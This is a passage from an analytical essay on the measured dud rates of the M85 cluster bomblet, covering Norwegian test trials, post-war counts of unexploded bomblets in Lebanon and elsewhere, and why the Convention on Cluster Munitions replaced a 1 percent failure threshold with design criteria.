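The M85 needs spin to arm. As the shell's rotation throws parts of the fuze outward, a slide moves the detonator into line beneath the striker. Too much spin seems to damage the fuze as the bomblets leave the shell, and the Norwegian testers saw more duds when the shells spun faster than about 160 times a second. King and colleagues estimate that a shell spins 147 to 162 times a second when it opens if it was fired at 650 meters per second, 185 to 195 times at 840, and 203 to 210 times at 930. British, German, Swiss and Israeli guns with longer barrels can reach 930 meters per second, but the Norwegian gun could not. Armies commonly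 fire this kind of long-range shell only with high charges, but two-thirds of the shells at Hjerkinn were fired with the lower charge.

The average also depended on that mix. If the testers had fired 166 of the 192 shells with the lower charge, and the failure rate for each charge had stayed the same, the expected average would have been just under 1 percent. Norway could then have announced that the same bomblets met the national limit.

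Britain averaged its results in a more questionable way. In a letter of March 2006, the Ministry of Defence combined the 2.3 percent failure rate from the 2005 trial with 0.74 percent from "acceptance proof" testing, and reported a rate of 1.9 percent. If the ministry weighted the results by the number of bomblets, about three-quarters of them came from the 2005 trial. Acceptance tests sample ammunition when an army takes delivery, whereas the 2005 trial used bomblets already in service. The M85 still failed the 1 percent threshold, but the combined figure obscured how much worse the bomblets in service had performed, failing three times as often as those in the acceptance tests. British commanders had assumed the 0.74 percent rate when they fired more than 100,000 M85s in Iraq in 2003. According to Human Rights Watch, the Pentagon's failure rates of 2 to 6 percent for most American bomblets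 also come from tests on new batches and on samples from storage.

The ground probably mattered most. Hjerkinn's test field is flat and covered with sand and gravel, a firm surface that suits impact fuzes. *Cluster weapons* (Dullum 2008), a technical survey for Norway's foreign ministry, reports that some bomblets of the M85's general class have dud rates above 50 percent on snow. Norway tried once, in 1999, to make the field more realistic by planting spruce trees on it. No bomblets got caught in them, and the testers concluded that vegetation had no effect. But olive trees have quite different foliage, and many bomblets later lodged in them in southern Lebanon.

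The trial barely tested the claim by the M85's supporters that soft ground didn't matter because the self-destruct mechanism would deal with any bomblet that failed on impact. Only 35 bomblets armed and then failed to explode on impact. The mechanism set off 26 of them and failed in the other nine. The remaining 95 of the trial's 104 duds had never armed, and the mechanism can't work in an unarmed bomblet. Without the mechanism there would have been 130 duds, a failure rate of 1.38 percent. Even a perfect mechanism would have left the 95 unarmed duds, or 1.01 percent, still above Norway's limit.

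A sample of 35 is far too small to establish how reliable the mechanism is. It worked 74 percent of the time, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 57 to 88 percent. This uncertainty hardly matters on gravel, where only about one bomblet in 270 uses the mechanism. But if 10 percent of bomblets armed and then failed to explode on landing in mud, and another 1 percent never armed, the final failure rate would be between roughly 2 and 5 percent, depending on the mechanism's true reliability. Firing more shells at gravel would narrow that range only slowly, because so few bomblets would use the mechanism. Testers would learn much more by firing a few dozen shells into soft ground.

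Age is harder to deal with. The bomblets at Hjerkinn were eight or nine years old, and the burning delay that sets off the M85's self-destruct mechanism is sensitive to ageing. Leon Springer, who directed the US Army's fuze management office, told an expert meeting in 2007 that "there is no test that can adequately substitute for actual ageing". An army can test samples from its stores every few years, but that doesn't help a state deciding whether to buy a new bomblet.

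Most of these choices made the bomblet more likely to work. King and colleagues infer that test results may often show the lowest failure rate a type can achieve. Their count in Lebanon, which gave a failure rate of around 10 percent, is consistent with that.

### Counting only the armed duds

Another way to lower the figure is to report the dangerous dud rate, which counts only armed duds. In an example from Norwegian People's Aid, 350 of 5,000 bomblets are duds, a failure rate of 7 percent. If 35 of those duds are armed, the dangerous dud rate is 0.7 percent. Germany had proposed a treaty limit of 1 percent using this measure.

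The difference was even greater at Hjerkinn, where nine armed duds among 9,408 bomblets make a dangerous dud rate of about 0.1 percent. The bomblet narrowly failed a 1 percent limit on all duds but would easily have met the same limit on armed duds. The M85's manufacturer, Israel Military Industries, cited a dangerous dud rate of 0.06 percent, and in a letter to an Australian parliamentary inquiry it compared that figure with rates of 20 to 40 percent for older American bomblets. King and colleagues point out that the American rates seem to be for all duds, so the comparison was unfair. The company may still have reported the 0.06 percent honestly. The Hjerkinn result is compatible with it, though a trial of 10,000 bomblets would prove a rate that low only if it produced no more than one armed dud.

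The argument for the measure is that an unarmed bomblet should be safe, because its detonator is out of line with the striker. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment expected to confirm this when it tested 136 unarmed duds from the 2006 trials, 95 of them M85s and 41 German DM1383s. Its staff put 133 of the duds into cement mixers for up to 30 minutes to imitate rough handling and transport. Thirty-two of them (24 percent) exploded, destroying 32 mixers. The share was 19 percent for the M85 and 35 percent for the DM1383.

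The establishment also dropped each dud up to three times from a height of 12 meters onto a steel floor, to imitate someone throwing it against a wall. In these tests, 2.4 percent of the M85s and 6.3 percent of the German duds exploded. In a bonfire, 9 percent of the M85s detonated and most of the others burned violently. In a separate test with inert bomblets, a single light hammer blow sometimes armed the fuze.

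The cement mixer tests disproved the claim that unarmed duds are harmless. A fuze that stopped partway through arming can resume when something shakes or strikes it. Half an hour in a mixer is a severe test, though, and the 24 percent is not the chance that a dud explodes when a child picks it up. The drop test is closer to that situation, and its rates were much lower. Adding the 18 M85s that exploded in the mixers to the nine armed duds triples the dangerous dud rate at Hjerkinn to about 0.3 percent. That rate depends on how hard testers shake the duds, which is a good reason to apply the limit to all duds.

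A drawback of limiting all duds is that designers get no credit for making duds safer. Dullum describes an American bomblet, the M80, with a battery-based mechanism meant to fire the detonator even when the fuze hasn't armed. That would leave the main charge on the ground without the part that sets it off. A regulator could reward such a design by requiring duds to survive a specified handling test, instead of assuming that unarmed ones are safe.

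### Testing to the American limit

The American export rule covers all "intended operational environments", so tests on a single gravel field would hardly be enough. In 2014, Sparrow and three colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that works for the Pentagon, studied how to test cluster munitions against the 1 percent limit. Several US allies wanted to improve their cluster munitions with American technology, and the law required evidence that the improved munitions would meet the limit. The analysts reviewed how the military had tested munitions for reliability, both during development and under conditions of use. They showed how testers could adapt those methods to the limit and analyzed pitfalls in such tests. Pentagon guidance asked for an approach tailored to each weapon, so it set no standard number of bomblets to test.

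A rough calculation shows how many firings testing "across the range" could require. Suppose a rule required a failure rate below 1 percent in each of 18 conditions, combining two propellant charges, three types of ground and three temperatures. Firing 299 bomblets in each condition and allowing no duds would take 5,382 bomblets. But a bomblet design with a failure rate of only 0.1 percent in every condition would have less than a 0.5 percent chance of passing all 18 tests. Firing 773 in each condition and allowing up to three duds in each would raise that chance to about 86 percent. This would take about 13,900 bomblets, one and a half times as many as Norway fired in 2006.

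King and colleagues argue that testing can never be comprehensive, because the possible combinations of conditions are almost limitless. They're right about the combinations, but a rule could require tests under the most important ones at a price a large army can afford. The price would rise if bomblets didn't fail independently, as the calculation assumes they do, or if a type's true failure rate were closer to the limit, which would require a far larger trial. Searching for duds in snow or undergrowth would also raise it, because the work is slow and dangerous. Even on open gravel, the Norwegians had to stop for a day when the wind rose above 20 knots, because the noise interfered with the sensors.

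Testers can fire fewer rounds by varying several conditions at once and estimating the effect of each from the whole set of results. The Institute for Defense Analyses' *Test and Evaluation*, a collection of research notes on statistical methods, uses designs of this kind to answer the question "How much testing is enough?" These designs save ammunition when conditions act more or less separately, but they can miss a combination that is much worse than either condition alone, such as a worn fuze landing in deep snow.

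### The case for trials

The Norwegian tests at Hjerkinn were useful, though critics of the M85 sometimes write as though tests were worthless. King and colleagues conclude that current testing practice "may have little or no utility" for predicting the risk to civilians after a war. That is a fair judgment of the headline failure percentage, but it understates what the Norwegians learned.

The testers accounted for every bomblet, which takes a dedicated site and a long cleanup. In a 2014 paper submitted under the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans these weapons, Norway listed 617,300 square meters of the old range as contaminated after two decades of test firing. It planned to hand the land over for civilian use by 2020.

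Trials also let testers change one thing at a time. The comparison of propellant charges pointed to spin as a cause of duds, and damaged fuzes from the field supported that explanation. Clearance teams could rarely make such a comparison, because they seldom know which charge a gun crew used. The Norwegians' cement-mixer experiment showed that a common assumption was false, a result its designers had not expected. The military tests new systems both to certify that they meet their requirements and to find serious design faults before full production, and a National Academies panel on defense testing recommended giving more weight to finding faults.

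A skeptic can also repeat a trial, which is how Norway came to doubt its original figures. But the same national stock had a failure rate of 2.04 percent in one test and 1.11 percent in the next. King and colleagues give no sample size for the earlier test, so the difference may be due to chance, to shells that shared a fault, or to different firing conditions. Most manufacturers and governments publish neither their data nor their test conditions, so outsiders can't repeat their tests.

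Trials can rule out a weapon even when they can't predict its failure rate in war, because failing an easy trial is much stronger evidence than passing one. A bomblet that leaves 2 percent duds on flat gravel will almost certainly do worse in a muddy orchard, so a regulator can reject it without testing it in mud. A bomblet that leaves 0.5 percent on gravel could still fail more often in mud, so it needs a harder test.

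Records of ordinary practice firing also help show which failure rates are plausible. Dullum cites Norwegian reports that cover five decades and several hundred thousand shots. The dud rate was about 5 percent for high-explosive artillery and mortar shells, 1 percent for hand grenades and 33 percent for illumination shells. Most of these munitions have more elaborate and expensive fuzes than bomblets do. Dullum concludes that a rate under 1 percent may be unrealistic for simple, cheap bomblet fuzes like those on the American M42 and M77.

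Manufacturers now say that newer designs have solved the problem. In February 2026, press reports said that the Pentagon had bought advanced cluster munitions with a claimed failure rate under 1 percent from an Israeli state-owned company. Norwegian People's Aid's *Study of the contemporary types of cluster munitions with self-destruct mechanisms*, a call for researchers that closed in March 2026, notes that there is no independent public analysis of how such mechanisms perform in the field. The organization offered up to 500,000 Norwegian kroner for a study, enough for researchers to collect existing evidence but not to run a trial on the scale of Hjerkinn.

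## Counts of unexploded bomblets after combat

The best field evidence on a bomblet with a self-destruct mechanism comes from southern Lebanon, where Israel fired M85s during its 34-day war with Hezbollah in 2006. King and colleagues counted the duds there for their 2007 study. Norway had already fired the same type of bomblet in trials at Hjerkinn, so the trial results can be compared with those from combat.

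### Estimating how many shells fell

Israel had not released its firing records, so King and colleagues estimated the number of shells from the debris. When an M85 shell opens in the air, its base drops off and a metal plate pushes the bomblets out of the back. The empty casing flies on and makes a crater beyond them. Each shell leaves one base, one plate and one casing, so the researchers could check a count of one against a count of another. They also looked for bomblet ribbons and for the holes where bomblets had exploded. Landowners and goatherds helped them, and had often marked duds with piles of stones.

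Multiplying the number of shells by 49 gives the number of bomblets. The calculated failure rate will be too high if the team misses a shell and too low if it misses a dud. For example, 17 duds from three shells give a rate of 11.6 percent, but if the team had overlooked a fourth shell, the true rate would be 8.7 percent.

### Ten percent at three sites

By October 2007 the UN's mine action center in southern Lebanon had recorded 943 cluster munition strikes. King and colleagues identified 107 places where Israel had used either the M85 or a nearly identical bomblet without a self-destruct mechanism. They confirmed the M85 at 19 of these and studied six in detail. Norwegian People's Aid searched sites as the UN center assigned them, so the six weren't a random sample. The center set its priorities by a site's location, without regard to the number of duds.

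A specially trained team cleared four of the six sites, first by eye and then with a detector to a depth of 20 centimeters. Three sites had enough debris for a firm estimate:

| Site | Duds | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East of Aytarun | 19 | At most 4 | 196 | At least 9.6% |
| Southeast of Aytarun | 17 | 3 | 147 | 11.5% |
| Bafliyah | 6 | 1 | 49 | 12.2% |

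The 19 duds east of Aytarun include seven that the team found, 11 that the Lebanese army had already destroyed at known spots, and one that had killed a goat. The researchers left out three others that the army reported but they couldn't confirm. They also assumed four shells when calculating the failure rate, although the direction of fire suggested that one had scattered its bomblets outside the site. With three shells, the rate would be 12.9 percent.

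At Bafliyah the team found 49 duds from four shells, but 43 of them came from three shells that had opened too low or hit the ground unopened. King and colleagues left those 43 out because they wanted to measure the bomblet's reliability. Counting them would have raised the site's failure rate to 25 percent. The Pentagon's 2017 standard, which covers only "properly dispensed" bomblets, would also exclude them, although they are no safer than the others for people farming the land.

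Together, the three sites had 42 duds among 392 bomblets, or 10.7 percent. If the bomblets failed independently, true rates from about 8 to 14 percent would fit that result. With the correlation of 0.05 assumed earlier for bomblets from the same shell, the range widens to about 6 to 18 percent. Because the estimate comes from only eight shells, it can't be more precise than "around 10 percent". But for the rate to be 1 percent, the 42 duds would need to have come from 86 shells, and an error that large in the shell count is very unlikely.

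### Working backward at Blida

At the other three sites the number of shells was uncertain, partly because other people had removed duds or debris before the researchers arrived. So King and colleagues calculated how many shells it would have taken to leave the duds found there if 1 percent of bomblets failed. In an olive grove at Blida, a bomb disposal team removed 26 unexploded M85s in two days, and a farmer said there were dozens more. At a 1 percent failure rate, 26 duds would mean about 2,600 bomblets, or 54 shells. At 10 percent, five or six shells would be enough.

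A film of a site between Debel and Rshaf showed about 20 duds in an area of 50 by 50 meters. At a 1 percent failure rate, it would take about 40 shells to leave that many. At a second site in Bafliyah, six duds were found, which would take 12 shells at the same rate, but the debris suggested that no more than two shells had been used.

This check depends on ruling out a very heavy strike on one spot, which could have happened in this war. Human Rights Watch's *The Impact of Israel's Use of Cluster Munitions in Lebanon* quotes an Israeli soldier who said that his unit fired everything it had in the last 72 hours, "all at the same spot". Still, 54 shells would have left 54 bases and 54 casings, and the researchers saw no sign of that many at Blida. The check is weaker at the site between Debel and Rshaf, where they found too little debris to estimate the number of shells.

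### Why the bomblets failed

Some M85s never armed because they were damaged on the way out of the shell. The bomblets sit in stacks, with the fuze of one inside the hollow base of the next. As the spinning shell throws them outward, the rim of one can crush the slot in its neighbor's fuze and trap the slide that has to move before the bomblet can arm. Faster spin makes this more likely. Other duds had lost their ribbons, or had been damaged by a collision or by fragments from a bomblet that exploded in mid-air. The self-destruct mechanism works only in an armed bomblet, so it can't help in these cases.

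About half of the duds from normally opened shells in Lebanon were fully armed, compared with nine of 104 at Hjerkinn in Norway. Armed duds made up about 5 percent of the bomblets in Lebanon and 0.1 percent in Norway, a fiftyfold difference, while unarmed duds were only about five times as common in Lebanon. Stronger propellant charges, which cause faster spin, may explain much of the difference in unarmed duds, but nobody outside the Israeli army knows which charges its crews used. Spin is a poor explanation for the armed duds, because those bomblets completed the arming sequence before both their impact fuze and their self-destruct mechanism failed.

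A single faulty part can cause both failures, because the two mechanisms share a detonator. King and colleagues also found bomblets in which the self-destruct delay had burned without setting off the charge. The manufacturer's trials had indicated that the self-destruct mechanism would work in 97 percent of armed bomblets, according to a British defense ministry letter quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Israel and Cluster Munitions*. At that rate, armed duds could not have exceeded 3 percent of the bomblets, even if every bomblet had failed to explode on impact. Rough handling can arm a dud after it lands, so the 5 percent figure may be somewhat too high, but the manufacturer's figure clearly did not hold in Lebanon.

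Soft ground, vegetation and mistakes by gun crews, such as misjudging the height of a slope, also cause duds. But King and colleagues call the conditions in Lebanon favorable, because professional crews fired well-kept ammunition in good weather, mostly onto hard ground, and without enemy artillery firing back. They expect the M85 to do worse in mud or when poorly trained troops fire it.

They also think age made little difference, which is less convincing. The M85s in Lebanon dated from 1990, so they were about 16 years old, roughly twice the age of those at Hjerkinn. The self-destruct delay is sensitive to ageing.

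### Objections to the Lebanon count

The sites were on the list because someone had found duds there, so strikes that left none could not enter the sample, a bias King and colleagues acknowledge. If the true failure rate were 1 percent, 61 percent of single shells would leave no duds, and the rest would have an average failure rate of 2.6 percent. For groups of three shells that left at least one dud, the average would be 1.3 percent. People may also report a field full of duds sooner than a field with one, which would add to the bias, but this effect would have to be enormous to make a 1 percent rate look like 10 percent.

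The Mines Advisory Group (MAG), a British clearance organization, estimated a failure rate of 1.5 to 3 percent at a site in Kfar Seer, a result that appears only in a footnote. MAG had made only a brief visit and expected a full search to find more duds. Even so, the estimate is a reason to doubt that the rate was consistently around 10 percent across Lebanon.

The interests behind the study also matter. Norwegian People's Aid campaigned against cluster munitions. Norway's foreign ministry paid for the study, which came out while the ministry was leading negotiations on a treaty to ban the weapons. But the co-authors included the chief scientist of Norway's military research establishment and a former British Army bomb disposal officer, and the Norwegian army itself owned M85s.

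The study is also unusually easy to check, because King and colleagues published the coordinates of nearly all 107 locations, their survey form and their reasoning for each site. When they had to choose between two ways of counting, they usually took the one that gave the lower failure rate. Chris Clark, the UN's program manager in southern Lebanon, had already estimated the M85's failure rate at 5 to 10 percent in April 2007. He said it was common to find at least three duds, or 6 percent, from a shell of 49 bomblets. His range overlaps with the study's, but he also drew on clearance work in Lebanon, so his estimate isn't fully independent.

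Some critics argued that nobody could calculate a failure rate without Israel's firing records. The records would improve the estimate, but Israel could have released them if they supported a much lower rate. In July 2007, before the study appeared, an Israeli military lawyer, Major Dorit Tuval, told Human Rights Watch that the rate for Israeli bomblets in general was "less than 10 percent as far as I know". Israel's military closed an internal inquiry that December but did not explain the high dud rates in its statements, according to Human Rights Watch's *Flooding South Lebanon*.

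Other governments argued that their bomblets were better. Switzerland said it had modified its version of the M85, but King and colleagues replied that small design changes would not affect most causes of failure. More recently, Lithuania has cited "significant advancements" in cluster munitions. Østern answers in *M85 study revisited*, a talk from late 2025, that no better bomblet exists or is on the way. Lithuania gave no failure rate in the passage she quotes, and she offers no field count of a newer design, so their statements don't settle the disagreement.

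### Older bomblets did worse

Most of the bomblets Israel fired were older American types, which failed much more often than the M85. UN staff projected an average failure rate of 25 percent for all types in Lebanon, with up to 70 percent in some places. Deminers found that in some strikes, 90 to 100 percent of the BLU-63 bomblets, which are dropped from aircraft, had failed. Human Rights Watch photographed a casing for these bomblets that was loaded in 1973 and had a one-year warranty.

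The average is much less certain than the M85 result. Human Rights Watch (2006) reported a UN expert's estimate of 50 percent. A speaker quoted on openparliament.ca, a website that records Canadian parliamentary proceedings, found a UN figure of 40 percent "difficult to believe on one level". The total number of bomblets is also a rough guess. UN staff started from a press figure of 160,000 artillery shells and assumed that between a tenth and a fifth were cluster shells with 88 bomblets each. They added the bomblets from 1,800 rockets that soldiers had described to a newspaper, for a total of 2.6 million to 4 million.

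By January 2008, clearance teams had destroyed about 138,000 duds of the types Israel used, or 3.5 percent of 4 million bomblets. That is a minimum, since teams were still finding duds and had not recorded all of their early work. The rest of the 25 percent figure is based on estimates.

Even in tests, failure rates for the American M77 rocket bomblet varied widely. The Pentagon reported 16 percent in 2000 and 5 percent in 2004, and some newly made batches had failed 23 percent of the time. Israeli soldiers told Human Rights Watch that they were trained to ignore the manufacturer's figure of 5 percent and assume 15 percent. An army has little reason to exaggerate its own weapon's failure rate to its gunners, so this training is good evidence that 5 percent was too low.

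Comparing the M85 with the Israeli bomblet that had the same body but no self-destruct mechanism shows the benefit of self-destruction better than comparing it with the American types, which also differed in age, design and storage. Clark put the Israeli bomblet's failure rate at 15 percent and the M85's at 5 to 10 percent. If the self-destruct mechanism accounts for the whole difference, it prevented between one-third and two-thirds of the duds.

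### British shells in Iraq and American shells in Ukraine

In Iraq, the number of bomblets fired was known but the number of duds was not, the reverse of the problem in Lebanon. Britain told Parliament that it had fired 2,098 shells containing 102,802 M85s in 2003. At the 0.74 percent failure rate its commanders assumed, these would have left about 760 duds. Knut Furunes, a Norwegian bomb disposal expert who worked there, recalled finding two or three duds per shell, and sometimes four. This implies a failure rate of 4 to 8 percent, or between 4,000 and 8,000 duds. He was speaking four years later, and nobody had recorded the clearance systematically, so his account only weakly supports the Lebanon result.

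The shells that the United States began sending to Ukraine in 2023 contain the older M42 and M46 bomblets, which have no self-destruct mechanism. The Pentagon claims a failure rate of at most 2.35 percent. *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*, from Norwegian People's Aid, calls that figure wrong and considers at least 20 percent more realistic, which is higher than the 14 percent in the Army's study of 2000.

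The Pentagon's figure is hard to believe for combat, because the M85 was a more advanced bomblet and failed about 10 percent of the time in favorable conditions. But Norwegian People's Aid based the 20 percent figure on experience of clearing these types in other countries, not on measurements in Ukraine, and published no site counts with it. The organization also described the M85 result as "at least 10%", which is firmer than the study's wording of around 10 percent.

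A few well-documented strikes could show whether the Pentagon is right. Four shells with 72 bomblets each would leave about seven duds at a failure rate of 2.35 percent, 40 at 14 percent and 58 at 20 percent. A rough count would be enough to distinguish 2.35 percent from the two higher rates, but telling 14 percent from 20 would take more strikes.

### Field data from 2025 and 2026

Clearance teams can't reach most of the places in Ukraine where they would need to count unexploded bomblets. Mine Action Review's *Clearing Cluster Munition Remnants 2026* (2026), an annual survey of clearance work, reports that Ukraine bars nongovernmental teams from within 20 kilometers of the front, and that officials have advised them to stay at least 30 kilometers away. The country has no reliable estimate of its contaminated area. Both sides have fired cluster munitions, and at least 15 types have been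 used, which makes it harder to match a dud to a shell. Drones now drop bomblets too, so a team that counted only shell debris would underestimate how many had fallen. Mine Action Review has asked Ukraine to record how many munitions it uses and the target of each strike, which would make later counts much more accurate.

The 2025 border fighting between Thailand and Cambodia may produce new evidence on the M85. Thai artillery fired M42, M46 and M85 bomblets in July and December, according to Mine Action Review. According to AKP's *CMAC Reports Massive Scale of Cluster Munition Contamination Along Cambodian-Thai Border*, the Cambodian Mine Action Centre, a government agency, estimated that 120,000 to 130,000 shells had carried 6 million to 7 million bomblets. This estimate is higher than the UN's highest for Lebanon, but it comes from one side in the conflict. Mine Action Review expects the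 newly contaminated area to be considerably smaller than the agency's survey suggests.

Even the type of bomblet can be disputed. Human Rights Watch's *Alleged Cluster Munition Remnant Kills Cambodian Boy* (2025) describes the death of Sern Sovann, a 10-year-old who had reportedly brought an object home from a field. The Cambodian agency blamed an unexploded M85. Thailand's military denied this, saying photographs of the damage did not match the cluster munitions it stocks.

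Teams around the world destroyed over 85,000 unexploded bomblets in 2025, according to MAG. Even a total this large doesn't give a failure rate by itself, because it doesn't show how many bomblets exploded as intended, and many of those destroyed came from old wars.

### Forty thousand duds at 1 percent

A failure-rate threshold doesn't limit how many bomblets an army fires. King and colleagues calculated that if all the bomblets fired into Lebanon had met a 1 percent limit, about 40,000 duds would still have remained. The UN's lower total of 2.6 million bomblets would give 26,000. By January 2008, deminers had confirmed that 38.7 square kilometers were contaminated. Spread evenly over that area, 40,000 duds would be about ten per hectare.

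Still, if the actual average was 25 percent, a 1 percent rate would have eliminated 24 of every 25 duds. Duds had killed or injured 192 civilians by January 2008, and if casualties had fallen in proportion, there would have been about eight. A threshold can therefore prevent most of the harm from a bombardment and still leave farmers unable to use their land safely.

The same failure rate can also leave very different numbers of duds, depending on the weapon. Østern compares 500 missiles that each have a single warhead with 500 that each carry 950 bomblets. At a failure rate of 10 percent, the first group leaves 50 duds and the second leaves 47,500. The second group would leave only 50 if about one in 9,500 bomblets failed. Showing a rate that low with 95 percent confidence would take a trial of roughly 28,500 bomblets with no duds.

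A low failure rate can also encourage an army to fire more. Human Rights Watch argued that the promise of few duds had "lulled" British forces in Iraq into taking less care with the M85. An army that halves its failure rate but fires three times as many bomblets leaves 50 percent more duds.

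## Why a 1% threshold failed in the cluster munitions negotiations

In 2007 and 2008, governments negotiating over cluster munitions heard that about 1 percent of M85 bomblets had failed in trials, but that counts in Lebanon put the figure near 10 percent. Some still wanted a treaty that would permit any type with a low enough failure rate. The resulting treaty, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, sets no failure rate. In 2011, the United States and other countries with large stockpiles tried to include a 1 percent limit on failures in a separate agreement, but about 50 states blocked it.

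### A percentage, a mechanism or a ban

Norway started the negotiations, known as the Oslo process, outside the CCW, where any party can block a new rule. At a conference in Oslo in February 2007, 46 of the 49 governments present agreed to conclude a treaty by 2008 that would prohibit cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Borrie (2009), in *Unacceptable Harm*, a history of the negotiations, says it was smart to leave open which weapons those were, because an early fight over definitions could have driven governments away. Borrie attended the talks as a UN researcher and Norway paid for the book, so his judgments about who won an argument call for some caution, but his account of what each government wanted draws on documents and more than 90 interviews.

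Germany proposed the clearest numeric test. In spring 2007 it circulated a draft CCW protocol that would have banned "unreliable" or "inaccurate" cluster munitions and let armies use the rest for ten years. The draft defined inaccurate munitions as those with effects outside a predefined target area. According to Borrie, it defined reliable munitions as those with a failure rate of no more than 1 percent. But Norwegian People's Aid reports that Germany's proposals limited the dangerous dud rate, which counts only armed duds, so the limit was much easier to meet.

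The ten-year transition would have given Germany time to replace its stock with shells whose submunitions use sensors to find a single vehicle. Governments that could not afford such shells objected that the plan suited only countries with the technology. Campaigners opposed relying on a percentage that nobody could verify.

Britain preferred to judge a bomblet by whether it had a self-destruct mechanism. British officials used the term "dumb cluster munitions" for the older types they were willing to give up. They wanted to keep the M85 and the M73, a bomblet fired in rockets from attack helicopters. They proposed to exempt the M73 as a "direct fire" weapon. Switzerland and Slovakia also defended self-destruct mechanisms. Most of the governments that wanted exceptions were US allies with their own stocks, and the exceptions they proposed tended to fit the weapons they owned or planned to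 buy.

Costa Rica, Indonesia, Lebanon and Zambia led the states that wanted a general ban. Many of their supporters were developing countries that saw no reason to treat bomblets differently from anti-personnel mines, which a 1997 treaty had banned outright. The Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance of campaign groups, also wanted a ban and asked negotiators to exclude from it only weapons that did not have the effects of cluster munitions.

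Russia took no part in the Oslo process, and in the CCW it rejected new restrictions and any duty to make technical improvements. China, India, Pakistan and South Korea held similar views at the time. A 1 percent limit was therefore too strict for several of the largest holders, and it also fell short of the ban that other states wanted.

### Who had to prove what

The International Committee of the Red Cross brought about 90 officials, soldiers and clearance specialists to Montreux, Switzerland, in April 2007. Dullum, the Norwegian defense scientist, told them that the M85's failure rate in Lebanon was probably above 5 percent. When someone asked why Norway did not test bomblets under more realistic conditions, Dullum replied that doing so regularly would create a big unexploded ordnance problem. Other participants pressed a Swiss procurement official to explain why Switzerland trusted its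 own M85s, and he finally said it was because they had been assembled in Switzerland.

The organizers then changed the structure of the draft treaty. The text discussed in Lima in May 2007 banned a defined subset of cluster munitions. The text for the Vienna conference that December covered every munition that releases explosive submunitions. It continued with the words "It does not mean the following" and three blank lines. A government that wanted to keep a weapon now had to propose wording for one of the blanks and persuade the other governments to accept it.

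This put the burden of proof on the weapon's owner, whereas Norway's own 1 percent limit had left open who bore it. If critics had borne it, they would have needed a study like the one in Lebanon for every type of bomblet, and could have done each study only after an army had used that type in a war. Because owners bore it, one good study was enough to discredit the evidence they all relied on. King and colleagues presented their M85 results in Vienna, and Borrie judges that no other study had as much immediate effect on the talks. King and colleagues had shown that a good trial result was poor evidence that a bomblet would fail no more than 1 percent of the time in combat, though they hadn't shown that every type fails more often than that.

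Several governments tried to save the idea of a reliability test by citing the Red Cross, which had called for an end to "inaccurate and unreliable" cluster munitions. They took this to mean that accurate and reliable ones were acceptable. The Red Cross delegation answered that the words described nearly all existing cluster munitions and were not criteria for exempting some of them.

Growing attendance also influenced the talks. The number of states rose from 49 in Oslo to 138 in Vienna, and many of the newcomers had no cluster munitions to give up. The Lebanon results gave them a strong argument, but they would probably have favored a wide ban without it. Britain and Switzerland still defended the M85 at the next conference, in Wellington in February 2008, so the study had not persuaded every state with a stockpile.

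### Five features in place of a rate

Negotiators met in Dublin in May 2008 to finish the treaty. On the first day, Germany submitted an amendment, *Proposal by Germany for the amendment of Article 2* (Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008), that still defined "reliable" cluster munitions as those with "a dud rate below one percent", without defining a dud. It would also have exempted munitions with only a few submunitions, each built to attack a single point target and able to self-destruct and self-deactivate. Norway also wanted to exempt such weapons, a position that had surprised some supporters of a total ban in Wellington.

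The final treaty kept the approach based on design and dropped the percentage. Under Article 2(2)(c), a munition escapes the ban only if it has all of these features:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

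The features address two dangers. Self-destruction and self-deactivation are meant to deal with duds, the only danger a failure rate addresses. The sensor and the limits on number and weight are meant to stop a weapon from scattering explosions over a wide area, where even bomblets that work perfectly can kill anyone present.

An inspector with one shell and its design drawings could check most of these features in an afternoon by counting the submunitions, weighing one and looking for the sensor, battery and electronic fuze. Showing a failure rate below 1 percent takes at least 299 firings without a dud, and the result covers only one set of conditions. The failure rate also varies with where an army fires the shell, while the features stay the same. For example, a Pentagon waiver for one guided rocket accepted a dud rate of 2 percent at ranges of 20 to 60 kilometers and 4 percent at shorter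 or longer ranges.

The difference is even greater after a war. France's Ogre shell held 63 bomblets of 244 grams each, with self-destruct mechanisms. Anyone who found an unexploded Ogre bomblet could show that it came from a banned type by weighing it. To show that the type had broken a 1 percent limit, which permits some duds, the finder would also need to know how many bomblets had been fired and how many had failed. This is why King and colleagues had to search for shell casings. France withdrew the Ogre from service when it signed the convention.

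Looking at a self-destruct mechanism doesn't reveal whether it works, and the convention doesn't specify how often it must work. The American Sensor Fuzed Weapon has sensors and self-destructing warheads, yet Human Rights Watch found failed ones in Yemen. The convention does limit the damage one unreliable shell can do. A shell with nine submunitions and a 10 percent failure rate leaves about one dud on average, while a rocket with 644 bomblets would need a failure rate of 0.14 percent to leave as few. But the convention doesn't limit how many exempt shells an army can fire.

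A list of features can also rule out a good design. The Sensor Fuzed Weapon was the only cluster munition that the Pentagon believed met its 1 percent limit, but it releases ten bomblets, one too many for the exemption. A future weapon with a dozen very reliable submunitions would be illegal too. The German SMArt 155 shell and the French-Swedish BONUS shell, which several governments at the talks wanted to protect, have few enough submunitions to qualify. Negotiators chose the numbers ten and four partly by considering which weapons they would ban or allow, so these limits are no more neutral than 1 percent, though they are much easier to check.

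Britain abandoned its exceptions in the last days of the Dublin conference, when Prime Minister Gordon Brown agreed to give up every type of cluster munition in British service. Grip's survey of the negotiations, *Limiting conventional arms for humanitarian reasons*, reports that by the middle of 2011 Germany and Britain had each destroyed more than half of their stocks, which had held 67 million and 39 million bomblets respectively.

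### The 1 percent clause of 2011

Some of the large powers that stayed outside the convention were willing to accept weaker rules in the CCW, where they could veto any proposal. The United States had helped block work on a cluster munitions protocol in 2006, but it changed its position in June 2007, as the Arms Control Association reported. The CCW talks then ran until 2011.

The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Draft Protocol on cluster munitions* (2011) used production date as its first test and would have prohibited all cluster munitions made before January 1, 1980. France said the date was meant to remove the early types that could not destroy or neutralize themselves. Like a weight limit, a production date is easy to check. The rule would have covered the American bombs loaded in 1973 that Israel dropped on Lebanon, which were some of the least reliable weapons of that war.

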